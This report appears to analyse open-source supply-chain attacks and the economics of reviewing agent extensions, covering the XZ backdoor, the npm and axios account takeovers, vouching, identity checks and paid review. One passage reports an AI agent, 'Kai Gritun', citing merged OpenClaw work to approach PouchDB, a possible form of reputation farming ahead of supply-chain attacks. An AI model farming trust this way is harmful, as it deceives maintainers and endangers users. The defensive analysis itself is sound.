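| April to June 2022 | Other accounts press Collin to work faster or step aside | 6 to 8 months |
| December 2022 | Tan adds changes to the project directly | 14 months |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release | 17 months |
| February 2024 | Tan publishes a release with a backdoor | 28 months |
| March 2024 | Andres Freund finds the backdoor | 29 months |

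The pressure began when an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Tan's work was waiting too long. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. A second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar replied a few weeks later that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer".

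Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized and suggested handing part of the project to someone else. By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

The email addresses behind the complaints seem to have appeared nowhere else on the internet, and many people now think the attacker invented both users. Collin could hardly have known that. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* notes that open-source maintainers often get this kind of criticism from real users.

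Freund, who had no role in the project, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March 2024 and publicly the next day. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said it was "caught by chance". Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems, had already included the harmful release.

Reviewing Tan's early changes more carefully would probably have made no difference, because they still look harmless in hindsight. Tan was a co-maintainer by the time of the attack and, as The Intercept (2024) notes, could add code without anyone's approval. An independent reviewer might have questioned the later changes, but this is far from certain. Collin seems to have accepted one harmful change from Tan in February 2024 without noticing the fault. In 2021, Tan's account had weakened a function in another project, libarchive. Nobody noticed that change at the time either, according to Ars Technica,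 as quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

### A similar approach that failed

Two and a half weeks after the XZ backdoor was disclosed, the heads of two open-source organisations warned that it might not be an isolated case. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe a series of similar emails, sent under different names, to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails urged the foundation to fix critical vulnerabilities in a popular project, without saying what these were, and asked it to make the sender a maintainer, though the sender had done little for the project before.

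The foundation gave nobody access. It recognised a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects and alerted their leaders. The alert doesn't establish that the senders were malicious, but a project has good reason to refuse such a request either way. OpenJS was in a much better position than Collin because the emails went to a council with several members and the project already had security policies. Collin had to deal with the complaints alone, in public, while apologising for being behind.

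The alert lists warning signs, including persistent requests to be promoted, support from other unknown accounts, and urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check. It also advises maintainers to notice when a conversation makes them feel inadequate. Most of these signs appeared in the XZ emails, but many impatient, honest users would also show them, so they are better treated as a reason to slow down than as proof of an attack.

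### Maintainers whose accounts were stolen

The attack on Junon took hours rather than years. In September 2025, he received an email that appeared to come from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It asked him to renew his two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that a site requests after a password. When he complied, the attackers got his password and a working authentication code. They published harmful versions of 18 packages that together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week.

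Junon apologised publicly the same day. In a post quoted by fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, he said the email had looked very legitimate, that he'd had a stressful week and that he should have paid more attention. The attackers locked him out of his account for nearly 12 hours. A colleague with publishing rights to some of the packages released clean versions of them, but apparently couldn't withdraw the harmful ones.

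The attack on axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, took more preparation. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces an account published by axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a convincing company workspace on the messaging service Slack, with what seemed to be staff profiles and channels full of posts. Saayman then joined a video call with what appeared to be several people. During the call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed gave the attackers control of the machine.

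On 31 March 2026, attackers used an Axios maintainer's npm account to publish two harmful releases. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the campaign to a North Korean group. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, admits that when a meeting requires new software, he clicks "yes" as quickly as possible to avoid being late. Many careful people probably do the same.

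Outsiders noticed the harmful axios releases within about 40 minutes and reported them on the project's page, but the attackers deleted the reports. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, tried to intervene but couldn't remove the stolen account's access or stop the attackers from undoing repairs, because that account had higher permissions, according to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). DigitalBrainJS contacted npm, which removed the releases about three hours after the first one appeared.

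Review would have had a better chance against this attack than against XZ. The first harmful axios release had the same source code as the last good one, plus a new dependency (another package it would install) that axios never used, so anyone comparing the two versions would have had only one addition to question. But the attackers published directly from Saayman's account, so nobody had to make that comparison before users could install the release. A registry that holds every release for a few hours, as WordPress.org does, would have had time to find the added dependency.

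### Reputation as a target

The axios attackers exploited the trust Saayman had earned, but other people try to build a reputation of their own with little effort. OpenClaw used to show badges for how many of a contributor's pull requests the project had merged, and maintainers treated a high number as a sign that the contributor could be trusted. Vincent Koc, one of the maintainers, told GitHub that people began copying other contributors' pull requests to raise their own counts. The team then had to work out which version was the original. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product.

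Koc believes the copiers wanted credibility, but not necessarily to attack anyone. Afroz and colleagues collected comments from open-source contributors and mentors, several of whom blamed the job market, where a busy GitHub profile can help an applicant. One commenter alleged in an online discussion that some people were building realistic profiles for later attacks on software supply chains, but that is not enough to establish how common the practice is.

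In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun offered to work on PouchDB, a JavaScript database. It introduced itself as an AI and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" as credentials, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The PouchDB maintainer who received the offer works for Socket, a security company, which warned that agents could use this kind of reputation farming to prepare supply chain attacks. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but its concern is reasonable because the agent was already using merged work at one project to approach another.

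A contribution record used to be fairly hard to fake because each plausible change required some knowledge of the project and hours of work. An agent can now provide much of that knowledge and do much of the work. OpenClaw merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors. At that rate, someone who sent 106 in a day, as one contributor did, would get about nine merged. The actual number would probably be lower, since maintainers may reject such a batch together. But even one merge in 17, or about six in total, would match the record that Kai Gritun cited.

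Maintainers also learn less from a change's appearance than they used to. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), which examined how projects govern AI contributions, found that maintainers worried a change could look complete without being correct. OpenClaw's maintainers now ask for other evidence, such as screenshots, test results and the contributor's conversation with the agent. Steinberger says screenshots can prove that a contributor tested the change. That may not remain true for long, since a mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues had already received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.

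A genuine record doesn't establish good intentions either. Tan did useful work on XZ for more than two years. AI mainly makes that approach easier to repeat, because one attacker could run many patient, helpful contributor accounts at once. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that reputation can't fully replace evidence about a specific change. A registry might therefore reasonably use an author's record to decide how soon a reviewer looks at a new version, but not whether anyone checks it.

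Honest newcomers are already harmed by the loss of trust. Afroz and colleagues used activity from 2023 and 2024 in 294 popular projects to predict what would have happened in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. People who sent a project only one pull request had it merged 18% less often than predicted, a fall from roughly one in two to two in five. For repeat contributors, the fall was 3.5%. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and other changes in 2025 may have contributed. Some of the rejected work was no doubt poor, but a good first contribution now arrives among many bad ones, and its author has no track record to help reviewers recognize it.

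### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents any one person, including a maintainer, from releasing a change to users alone. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend a second reviewer where possible. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) also proposes approval by several people, as a lesson from XZ.

The rule is most useful against stolen accounts. If a team has *n* reviewers and each account has a chance *q* of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, then:

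chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose *q*, the chance that a given reviewer's account is stolen in a year, is 0.5% (an invented figure). A team of 35 then has a 16% chance of having at least one account stolen in a year, and a team of 700 has a 97% chance. Adding volunteers to clear a queue also gives attackers more accounts to try. If an attack needs two accounts, the risk for the team of 35 falls to 1.3%, even if every stolen account stays usable all year. But one campaign could target several reviewers at once, so the real reduction would be smaller.

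Two-person approval would have done less at XZ. Collin would have been the second person, and he seems to have missed the fault in at least one of Tan's changes. An attacker with several identities might also get two of them onto the team, so the rule works only if a project knows that its two approvers are different people. In 2023, Collin and Tan accepted changes from a "Hans Jansen", who has no other known presence online and later urged Debian to adopt the harmful release.

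A two-person rule also has to cover publication. If axios had required two people to accept changes to its repository, the attackers could still have published from Saayman's account. In May 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, introduced an option that holds each release until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's announcement doesn't say that a second person must give the approval, so an attacker with full control of one maintainer's account and computer might still be able to publish.

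A second full reading doubles a volunteer team's reviewing hours, and the benefit can be modest if reviewers share blind spots. A project with one maintainer can't adopt the rule, and newcomers have to wait until two people are free. A registry could limit the extra work by requiring two people only for rare, powerful actions, such as appointing a reviewer, overruling a scanner or transferring a popular extension to a new owner.

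### Stronger authentication

Junon had two-factor authentication, but a person can be tricked into typing a code into a fake site. Passkeys and hardware security keys make this harder because they work only with the genuine site. They would probably have stopped the attack on Junon. They might not have helped Saayman, who also had two-factor authentication, because the attackers controlled the computer he worked on. They would not have stopped Tan, who was the legitimate owner of the account.

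Since June 2026, npm has also blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This could have stopped the axios attack, since Tafani-Dereeper found that the account's email address had changed by the time of the harmful release. It's less clear that it would have helped Junon, who thought his address had stayed the same. An honest maintainer who changes their email address just before an urgent security fix would have to wait or ask a colleague to publish it.

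Stronger authentication takes little effort for a reviewer who only has to register a key, but changing how software gets published can take much more. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports maintainers' responses to npm's new rules. Samuel Attard supported the rules but had to convert more than 50 packages for Electron, a tool for building desktop apps. Eric Cornelissen warned that if access tokens (long passwords for automated tools) expired often and were tedious to replace, developers would create overly powerful ones to save time. Jordan Harband doubted that short expiry times would have prevented any real incident, because attackers tend to use tokens soon after stealing them.

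A registry can spare newcomers nearly all of this by requiring keys only from people who can approve or publish. For a volunteer team, this seems the best value of the remedies, though it can't be expected to expose a dishonest member.

### Separate rights to review and to release

A project can also prevent the people who accept changes from publishing them. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam advise limiting who has publishing rights on npm. If XZ had separated these roles, Tan would have had to get the harmful changes past whoever prepared the release. That person would still have needed to look closely to catch them, and Collin had handed over releases partly because he had too little time.

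Trusted publishing lets a registry accept releases from a project's automated build system, so nobody has to store a publishing password. The last good axios release arrived this way, while the harmful ones came directly from Saayman's account. GitHub says the community treats a sudden switch like this as a reason to investigate. Attard wanted to make trusted publishing almost irreversible once a package had used it. That would have blocked the route the attackers used to publish the main version of axios, though an older version still relied on a stored token.

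For an agent registry, the equivalent would be a system that publishes only the exact files a reviewer approved, so that reviewers couldn't substitute another version and authors couldn't bypass review. A dishonest reviewer could still approve a harmful file, but the system would record who approved it.

More reviewers should hold emergency powers than release rights. DigitalBrainJS knew about the axios attack but lacked the permissions to stop it, and Junon's colleague could only publish over the harmful versions. If every reviewer could temporarily freeze a colleague's account or a listing, any of them could respond. An attacker could misuse that power, but an unjustified freeze usually does less damage than a harmful release.

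Separating review from release requires more people. A team would need at least two reviewers and two people who can release, so that holidays don't stop the work. With fewer, security fixes will sometimes have to wait until one person is available. Newcomers are little affected, though their accepted contributions may take longer to reach users.

### Vouching by known members

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses it accepts contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for, and can block others by denouncing them (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. According to the tool's description on ecosyste.ms, submitting a change no longer takes enough effort to show that someone understands it, but every project still has a group of people it trusts.

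Vouching should work well against bulk submissions. The twelve accounts behind the ClawHub campaign, for example, would have had to find someone to vouch for them. Vouching would also have made the complaints at XZ count for less, because Kumar and Ens were unknown. But it wouldn't have kept Tan out, because Collin knew Tan's work and would almost certainly have vouched for it. It also doesn't stop someone who steals a trusted account, because the account keeps the endorsements its owner earned.

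Projects can combine their lists of trusted contributors so that someone trusted in one project doesn't have to start again in another, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This is convenient for honest contributors, but it also spreads mistakes. If each of 20 projects independently has a 1% chance of vouching for a particular attacker, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. A project that accepts an endorsement from any of the 20 is therefore much easier to enter than one that relies on its own judgement.

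An endorsement system is hardest on newcomers without connections. Koc says that a good proportion of OpenClaw's merged first-time pull requests came from people who weren't developers and had a specific problem to solve. Such people are unlikely to know a maintainer. The team also has to maintain the list and deal with people who think a denouncement is unfair. A registry could reduce the harm to newcomers by letting unknown authors submit one extension at a time, with a full review, and reserving larger limits for endorsed authors.

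### Identity checks

Verifying that each reviewer is a real, distinct person would make it harder for one attacker to run several accounts. It would also help honest owners recover stolen accounts, since a registry that had already verified Junon's identity could have confirmed who he was. Some participants at the agency meeting said organisations were already checking the identities of all the open-source maintainers whose work they used, and warned that attackers could otherwise use fake accounts. Others thought such checks went against the nature of open source.

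An identity document doesn't show what its owner intends, and a government-backed attacker may be able to supply a convincing one. Informal checks are even weaker. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest asking whether anyone has met a maintainer at an event or seen them in a meeting. Meeting in person is reasonable evidence, but a video call is less reassuring after Saayman's experience, in which the attackers copied a real founder's likeness and filled the meeting with apparent colleagues.

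Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and only 39% said their projects were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement. More said their projects were likely to ask contributors to show that they understood their own submissions (67%) or to tighten automated tests (73%). To verify identities, a volunteer team would have to pay for a checking service or store sensitive documents itself. Some honest people would leave, including those who use a pseudonym for safety. Identity checks could also lead teams to judge people by nationality. Participants at the agency meeting discussed banning software if authorities found inappropriate foreign influence, and a careless version of that policy would exclude many harmless contributors.

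These drawbacks are easier to justify for a small team of reviewers than for everyone who wants to publish a skill. Even then, a trusted outside organisation could do the check and the registry could keep only the result, so reviewers could still use pseudonyms in public.

### Slower promotion

Tan waited a long time before attacking XZ, so making people wait longer for powerful rights might not have prevented the attack. A one-year minimum would have changed nothing, since Tan waited 14 months before first adding changes directly. A two-year minimum for release rights would have delayed Tan's first release by about seven months, but Tan waited 11 months after that release before attacking. Long waits deter attackers who want quick results, but they are less of an obstacle to someone who can leave an AI agent to make useful contributions in the meantime.

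A waiting period also reduces the number of reviewers a team can use. Suppose volunteers all leave after about two years and may approve extensions alone only after the first. If the team recruits steadily, about half of its members are on probation at any time, and someone has to check their decisions. WordPress trained its 2026 recruits for two months, which is probably closer to what a team with a growing queue can manage.

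A fixed rule for promoting maintainers may be more useful than a long one. If Collin could have said that two other people had to approve any new maintainer, and that complaints wouldn't speed this up, Kumar and Ens would have had less to gain from wearing him down. But the project didn't have two other people who could give that approval. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam call good support for maintainers the main deterrent to this kind of attack, and they blame much of the pressure on companies that depend on small volunteer projects but give very little back.

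## What paid review adds

Companies already pay for nearly all of the community review at WordPress.org. Apple employs reviewers for its App Store, and several foundations and grant programmes pay people to protect open-source software, though seldom to review submissions. Pay makes reviewers' hours more dependable, but it hasn't reliably kept queues short, because submissions can grow faster than the number of paid reviewers.

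### The companies behind WordPress's reviewers

Seven companies sponsored plugin reviewers in 2025, and *Contribute to the Plugins Team!* lists what each company's people did. An eighth sponsor, Automattic, helped pay for infrastructure and tools. All the counts below are minimums.

| Sponsor | Main business | New-plugin reviews | Share of the year's total | Email replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awesome Motive | Plugins | 4,200 | 33% | 15,000 |
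| SiteGround | Hosting | 3,300 | 26% | 13,000 |
| Hostinger | Hosting | 2,900 | 23% | 6,900 |
| group.one | Hosting and plugins | 800 | 6% | 1,900 |
| GoDaddy | Hosting | 600 | 5% | 900 |
| 10up | Building websites | 300 | 2% | 1,100 |
| WPVibes | Plugins | 200 | 2% | 600 |
| Together | | 12,300 | 97% | 39,400 |

The year's total was 12,713 plugins, according to *A Year in the Plugins Team*. If both sources count reviews the same way, people without a sponsor reviewed at most about 400 new plugins, or eight a week. Some sponsored reviewers may have started unpaid, since WordPress offers to match people who finish its training with companies that want to sponsor someone.

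Three companies supplied more than four-fifths of the reviews, so the team depends heavily on their budgets. If Awesome Motive withdrew, the team would lose about a third of its first reviews, more than twice the shortfall that caused the spring 2026 backlog.

Sponsorship also creates a conflict of interest. A reviewer whose sponsor sells plugins may have to judge a competing product, and could delay it or study its code before release. WordPress's figures are counts of reviews, not outcomes, so favouritism wouldn't show up in them. Sponsors also have honest reasons to want a safe directory. A hosting company, for example, has to deal with customers whose sites get hacked.

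WordPress could reduce the risk by not assigning reviewers plugins made by their sponsor or its direct competitors. The team has seven sponsors, so other reviewers could take those plugins. This would be harder for a registry of agent extensions if a single AI company paid all the reviewers and a rival submitted an MCP server.

### Foundation staff at OpenClaw and PyPI

OpenClaw became a non-profit foundation in mid-2026 and hired its first full-time team, with six people in engineering and four in operations. When it announced this, OpenClaw also credited Tencent, a Chinese technology company, with adding full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Among agent registries, these maintainers are the closest equivalent to WordPress's sponsored reviewers, but OpenClaw doesn't say how many there are or whether they read new skills. OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its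 largest donor and OpenAI as another major donor, but doesn't give amounts.

Much of the paid work at OpenClaw concerns the agent's own code. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger counted 1,142 security advisories, about 17 a day, and said that volunteers alone struggled to handle them. Company engineers, particularly from NVIDIA, helped check the reports and strengthen the code. This work makes the agent safer but adds no reviewer hours for skills.

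The Python Package Index (PyPI) spends its security money mostly on responding to problems after publication. In 2023, Amazon Web Services gave $144,000 over one year for improvements that included a new safety and security engineer (PyPI, 2023). Alpha-Omega, a funding programme within the Linux Foundation, now pays for that engineer, Mike Fiedler, and for a second security role covering Python more widely (Python Software Foundation, *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026*, 2026). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes Fiedler as PyPI's only full-time safety hire, helped by a handful of volunteer administrators.

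PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million files in 2025. Spending five minutes reading each file would have taken 325,000 hours, or about 177 people working 1,840 hours each. PyPI lets authors publish without this review and relies on people to report malware. Its team processed more than 2,000 reports that year, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, according to PyPI (2025). That is fast for a small team, but users can install a harmful package in the meantime. Larson (2026) reports in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* that people downloaded compromised versions of LiteLLM, an AI package, 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined it.

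### Grants for training and hardening

Most grants pay for training or for fixing a project's weak points before anyone exploits them. The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund gives each project $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, six and twelve months in. The latest group of 50 projects received more than $500,000 in all, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (2026). GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* also lists $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service, which projects can use to run software but not to pay reviewers.

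OpenClaw took part and came away with an incident response plan and an audit of its repository's automated workflows. Lehman told GitHub that agents can do nearly anything a maintainer asks, and that the course taught him what to ask for. Knowing that may well make his review hours more productive, but the fund doesn't expect projects to spend the money on reading submissions.

Alpha-Omega has made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation will manage. The new money is mainly meant to help maintainers handle the flood of vulnerability reports that AI tools now produce. Part of it pays for a full-time engineer for the programming language Rust, according to the Rust Foundation's *An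 AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

The German government also funds some of this work. Its Sovereign Tech Agency paid the security company Trail of Bits for PyPI's second audit, according to PyPI (2026). The auditors examined PyPI's own code, not the packages it hosts. They reported 14 findings, and the engineer whose job Alpha-Omega funds worked on the fixes.

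| Who pays | Amount or staff | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress sponsors | Seven companies' reviewers; no amounts published | Review before listing |
| Apple | Nearly 500 reviewers in its last published figure | Review before listing and at each update |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Ten staff | Engineering and running the project |
| Tencent, for OpenClaw | Full-time maintainers; number not published | Security, stability and work on ClawHub |
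| Alpha-Omega, for Python | Two security roles | Malware response and hardening |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | $10,000 for each of 50 projects | Training and hardening |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, for PyPI | No amount published | One audit |

Only the WordPress sponsors and Apple clearly pay people to read submissions before users can get them.

### Apple's reviewers

Apple has paid people to review every app and update since the early days of the App Store, so it is the closest example of what a well-funded gate can do. Its staffing figures come from Fortune (2009) and MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021), which drew on official filings and trial documents, and from an app developer's essay, *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* (2026), which quotes Apple's website for 2024. The last column gives the time per submission, assuming a 40-hour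 week without breaks or meetings.

| Date of figures | Reviewers | Submissions a week | Reviewer time per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40 | 8,500 | 11 minutes, shared by two people |
| 2021 trial documents | 500 | 100,000 | 12 minutes |
| 2024 | Nearly 500 | 130,000 | 9 minutes |
| October 2026 | Not published | 378,000 | 3 minutes, if there are still 500 reviewers |

To keep the 2024 pace, Apple would have needed about 1,450 reviewers by October 2026. It may have hired some, but it told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded automation, prioritized updates to existing apps and discouraged repeated submissions with the same faults (*App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood*, 2026). Even before the surge, in 2019, Apple expected each reviewer to review 50 to 100 apps a day and tracked their hourly output with software, according to 9to5Mac (2019).

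Apple rejected 2,093,244 of the 9,100,620 submissions it reviewed in 2025, or 23%. About 1.35 million rejections fell under the "performance" section of its rules, the largest group, and only about 151,000 fell under "safety", according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Those sections are broad, and a fraudulent app could break rules in several of them, but much of what Apple's reviewers do seems to be quality control, as it is at WordPress.org.

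Harmful apps also get past paid reviewers. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit fraud. Apple did catch these apps, but users could install them first. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, lists scams that Apple had approved, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass. He argues that reviewing small updates from long-established developers takes reviewers' time away from catching such fakes.

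Friedman's remedy, a programme for trusted developers, would free a lot of time, but their updates should still get some check, since thieves can take over their accounts. Hiring more reviewers could also help, because nine minutes is very little time to find a hidden fault and a larger staff could take longer over suspicious apps. *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* argues that hiring wouldn't fix the App Store at all, because good curation doesn't depend only on the amount of labour. That goes too far, but the essay is right that extra people help only if someone gives them the right job. No published comparison seems to show whether paid reviewers catch more harmful submissions than volunteers with the same time and training.

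### Whether pay clears a queue

Paid support cleared two backlogs at PyPI. When PyPI's first paid support specialist, Maria, started in July 2024, requests to recover lost accounts were four months behind and disputes over package names were 16 months behind. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) reports that both backlogs were gone by the end of 2025, and that the typical first response took a day and a half for account requests and a week for name disputes. Maria also wrote down the procedures, which nobody had done before.

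PyPI's paid hire resolved 2,221 account requests and about 500 name disputes in 2025, roughly 52 a week in total, and had time left for other work. Volunteers had been falling behind on PyPI's queue, but it was small enough for one hire to clear. ClawHub gains about 2,450 listings a week, too many for one hire to handle.

Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, reviews the apps that outside developers offer them, and its queue was more like ClawHub's. In February 2026, in *Longer App Store Review Times*, Shopify apologised for delays and asked developers not to resubmit, because that would send them to the back of the queue. Two months later, in *App Store review updates*, it admitted that its review process hadn't kept up with submissions. It had rebuilt the process so that developers could run an AI check before submitting and couldn't resubmit until they had dealt with every fault.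 Staff still reviewed each app by hand.

Developers who replied to that announcement reported much longer waits than Shopify did. One had waited more than five weeks, another thought the queue was at least seven weeks long, and a third was approaching three months. The third developer said new connections to its service had fallen from over 300 a month to about 200 during the delay. People with complaints are the most likely to reply, so these waits may not be typical, but they show that a company with paid reviewers can let a queue grow long enough to harm honest authors.

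Slow review can delay security improvements even before developers submit them. According to one reply, a developer had put off a change to the app's login system for weeks because it would have made the test instructions wrong, and a failed review meant starting again.

Obsidian also tried hiring. A team member wrote in the forum thread *Recurrent* that the company had added reviewers and improved its review bot but still had a backlog. Users reported waits of about three months. The team member blamed the combination of free submission, a manual final stage and the rise of AI-written plugins. Obsidian's paid reviewers also had other duties, so they didn't review full-time. The company later automated its reviews.

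Apple and some developers give different accounts of its review times. In October 2026 Apple reported an average of 1.5 days, the same as in April, when 9to5Mac reported review volumes of just over 200,000 a week. Several game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks. One had five apps that Apple had not reviewed after more than a week, though Google had approved them within 24 hours. The studios spoke anonymously and may not be typical.

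Both accounts can be true, because most of Apple's submissions may be updates that pass quickly. If 95% of submissions took one day and 5% took 11 days (invented figures), the average would be 1.5 days. A registry that publishes only an average could also hide long waits for new authors.

### The cost of one review

The cost of a review depends mainly on the reviewer's hourly cost and the time spent on each submission. Let *w* be the cost of one working hour, *t* the hours for a first reading, *c* the hours for corrections and correspondence, *a* the share of submissions that lead to an appeal, *g* the hours per appeal, and *s* the extra share of hours that goes on training. Then:

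cost per submission = *w* × (*t* + *c* + *a* × *g*) × (1 + *s*)

A reasonable value for *w* is $70 an hour, including taxes and paid leave. AWS's $144,000 for PyPI comes to $78 an hour over 1,840 working hours, but it covered more than one person's pay. The true cost could easily be half or double the $70, depending on where reviewers live and how much security expertise they have.

The other inputs are rougher. Fifteen minutes for the first reading is quick but plausible for a skill. Another 15 minutes for corrections is probably low, since WordPress plugins averaged more than four reviews each. Apple rejected 23% of submissions, and developers appealed about 16% of its removals from the store. Their appeal rate for rejections may differ, but if it is similar, these figures suggest that about 4% of submissions would lead to an appeal. Each appeal might take an hour. If a reviewer trains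 for two months and stays for two years, training adds about 9% to the hours, and the trainers' time might bring that to 15%.

With these values, a submission takes 37 minutes and costs about $43:

$70 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 × 1) × 1.15 = $43.47

The table gives yearly costs at that rate and under two alternatives. "Quick" assumes five minutes for reading and five for corrections, which might suit small updates. "Thorough" assumes two people who each read for half an hour, with the other values unchanged.

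| Kind of review | Cost per submission | 700 a week | 14,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | $17 | $0.6 million a year, 5 staff | $12 million a year, 94 staff |
| Standard | $43 | $1.6 million a year, 12 staff | $32 million a year, 246 staff |
| Thorough | $104 | $3.8 million a year, 29 staff | $76 million a year, 587 staff |

The lower volume is close to WordPress's record month, and the higher one equals 2,000 new or changed skills a day. The costs leave out managers, software and office space. They also assume that each extra reviewer is as productive as the last, which may not be true if a registry has to find hundreds of people at once.

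A mid-sized company could afford standard review at 700 submissions a week. By the same calculation, the WordPress sponsors' 12,300 reviews were worth roughly $530,000 in 2025, slightly more than GitHub's fund spent on its latest 50 projects. At 14,000 submissions a week, standard review would use up the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million in less than five months. Only a large company or a well-funded foundation could spend at that rate every year.

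Catching a malicious skill costs much more than reviewing a single skill. If one skill in 106 is malicious, as in the April count of ClawHub, and reviewers catch them all, each catch costs about $4,600. If one in 630 is malicious and reviewers miss 40% of them, each catch costs about $46,000. That may still be good value when a single skill could steal thousands of people's passwords, but a registry should compare it with what else the money could achieve.

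### Who should pay

Charging authors is the most direct way to make review funding rise with the number of submissions. Apple already charges developers $99 a year. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a prediction by Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, that the first submission will stay free, each app will get about four free updates a year, and developers will pay for more updates or faster review. Shoemaker says Apple has discussed charging for reviews more than once.

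A fee would deter bulk attacks. One account published 677 malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026, which would have cost about $29,000 at $43 each. A fee would do much less to deter an attacker who submits one carefully made skill or pays with a stolen credit card. Apple says it stopped criminals from using 5.4 million stolen credit cards in 2025.

A fee would burden small authors most. Whoever wrote the five-line meeting-notes skill would have to pay $43 to give it away, and many such authors would not bother, particularly students and people in poorer countries. Developers in *TabControl Scam and the App Review Queue* (Tsai, 2026) objected similarly to paid tiers, and one warned that barriers to submission would leave Apple's platforms short of new ideas. Another proposed slower reviews for new developers and a limit of one or two new apps a month. Such a limit would hardly hinder honest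 beginners, but an attacker can get round it by opening more accounts.

Charging for updates would be worse for safety than charging for new extensions, because authors would have a reason to delay security fixes and submit them together. A fee also doesn't guarantee quick service. One developer who had paid Apple's $99 fee complained in *First iOS release stuck in "Waiting for Review" since July 21, 2026* (2026) that Apple hadn't begun a first review or answered a request for help. A refundable deposit on new extensions seems fairer, because honest authors would get their money back when the extension passed. The registry would then need another way to fund the review.

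There is a case for governments paying for review, since stolen passwords and hacked computers harm people who never chose the extension. Governments are better suited to funding audits and shared tools than reviewers' salaries, which a budget change could end at short notice. A government that paid for review might also want a say in which extensions passed. Governments already make such demands without paying. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because of government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia.

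AI companies profit when agents can do more, and their coding tools are one reason there are now so many submissions. It seems fair for them to pay part of the cost of review, and seven technology companies, most of which build AI models, already do something similar through the Linux Foundation. But reviewers might then depend on the companies whose products they judge. OpenClaw's foundation aims to be neutral ground for every AI lab, but OpenAI is a major donor and also employs Steinberger, who still makes the project's technical decisions. Favouritism would be harder if several rivals paid into a common fund and no donor chose the reviewers.

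The owner of a registry has the strongest duty to pay for review, because it decides how many extensions to admit and what to tell users about their safety. Paying for each review also gives the owner a reason to limit submissions or reject obvious copies early, while an owner that relies on volunteers can leave them the extra work as the registry grows. This argument applies to a company such as Anthropic or Apple, but not to a community list on GitHub, whose owner may be an unpaid maintainer with no income from the list. Such a maintainer could reasonably accept fewer entries, or tell users plainly that nobody has checked the code behind the links.

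## Automated screening as the first gate

Few registries could afford to pay people about $43 to review each submission. An automated scan takes seconds or minutes, and both ClawHub and Obsidian now scan every new version. In tests on skills already known to be malicious or harmless, the best scanners caught 85% to 98% of the malicious ones but also flagged 5% to 23% of the harmless ones. Malicious skills are so rare at a real registry that most of the skills these scanners flagged would be harmless.

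### ClawHub's pipeline

ClawHub added its first outside scanner in early 2026, after attackers published hundreds of malicious skills. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files for malware, would scan every skill after publication and again each day. By mid-2026, according to OpenClaw, each new version had to go through several checks before ClawHub published it.

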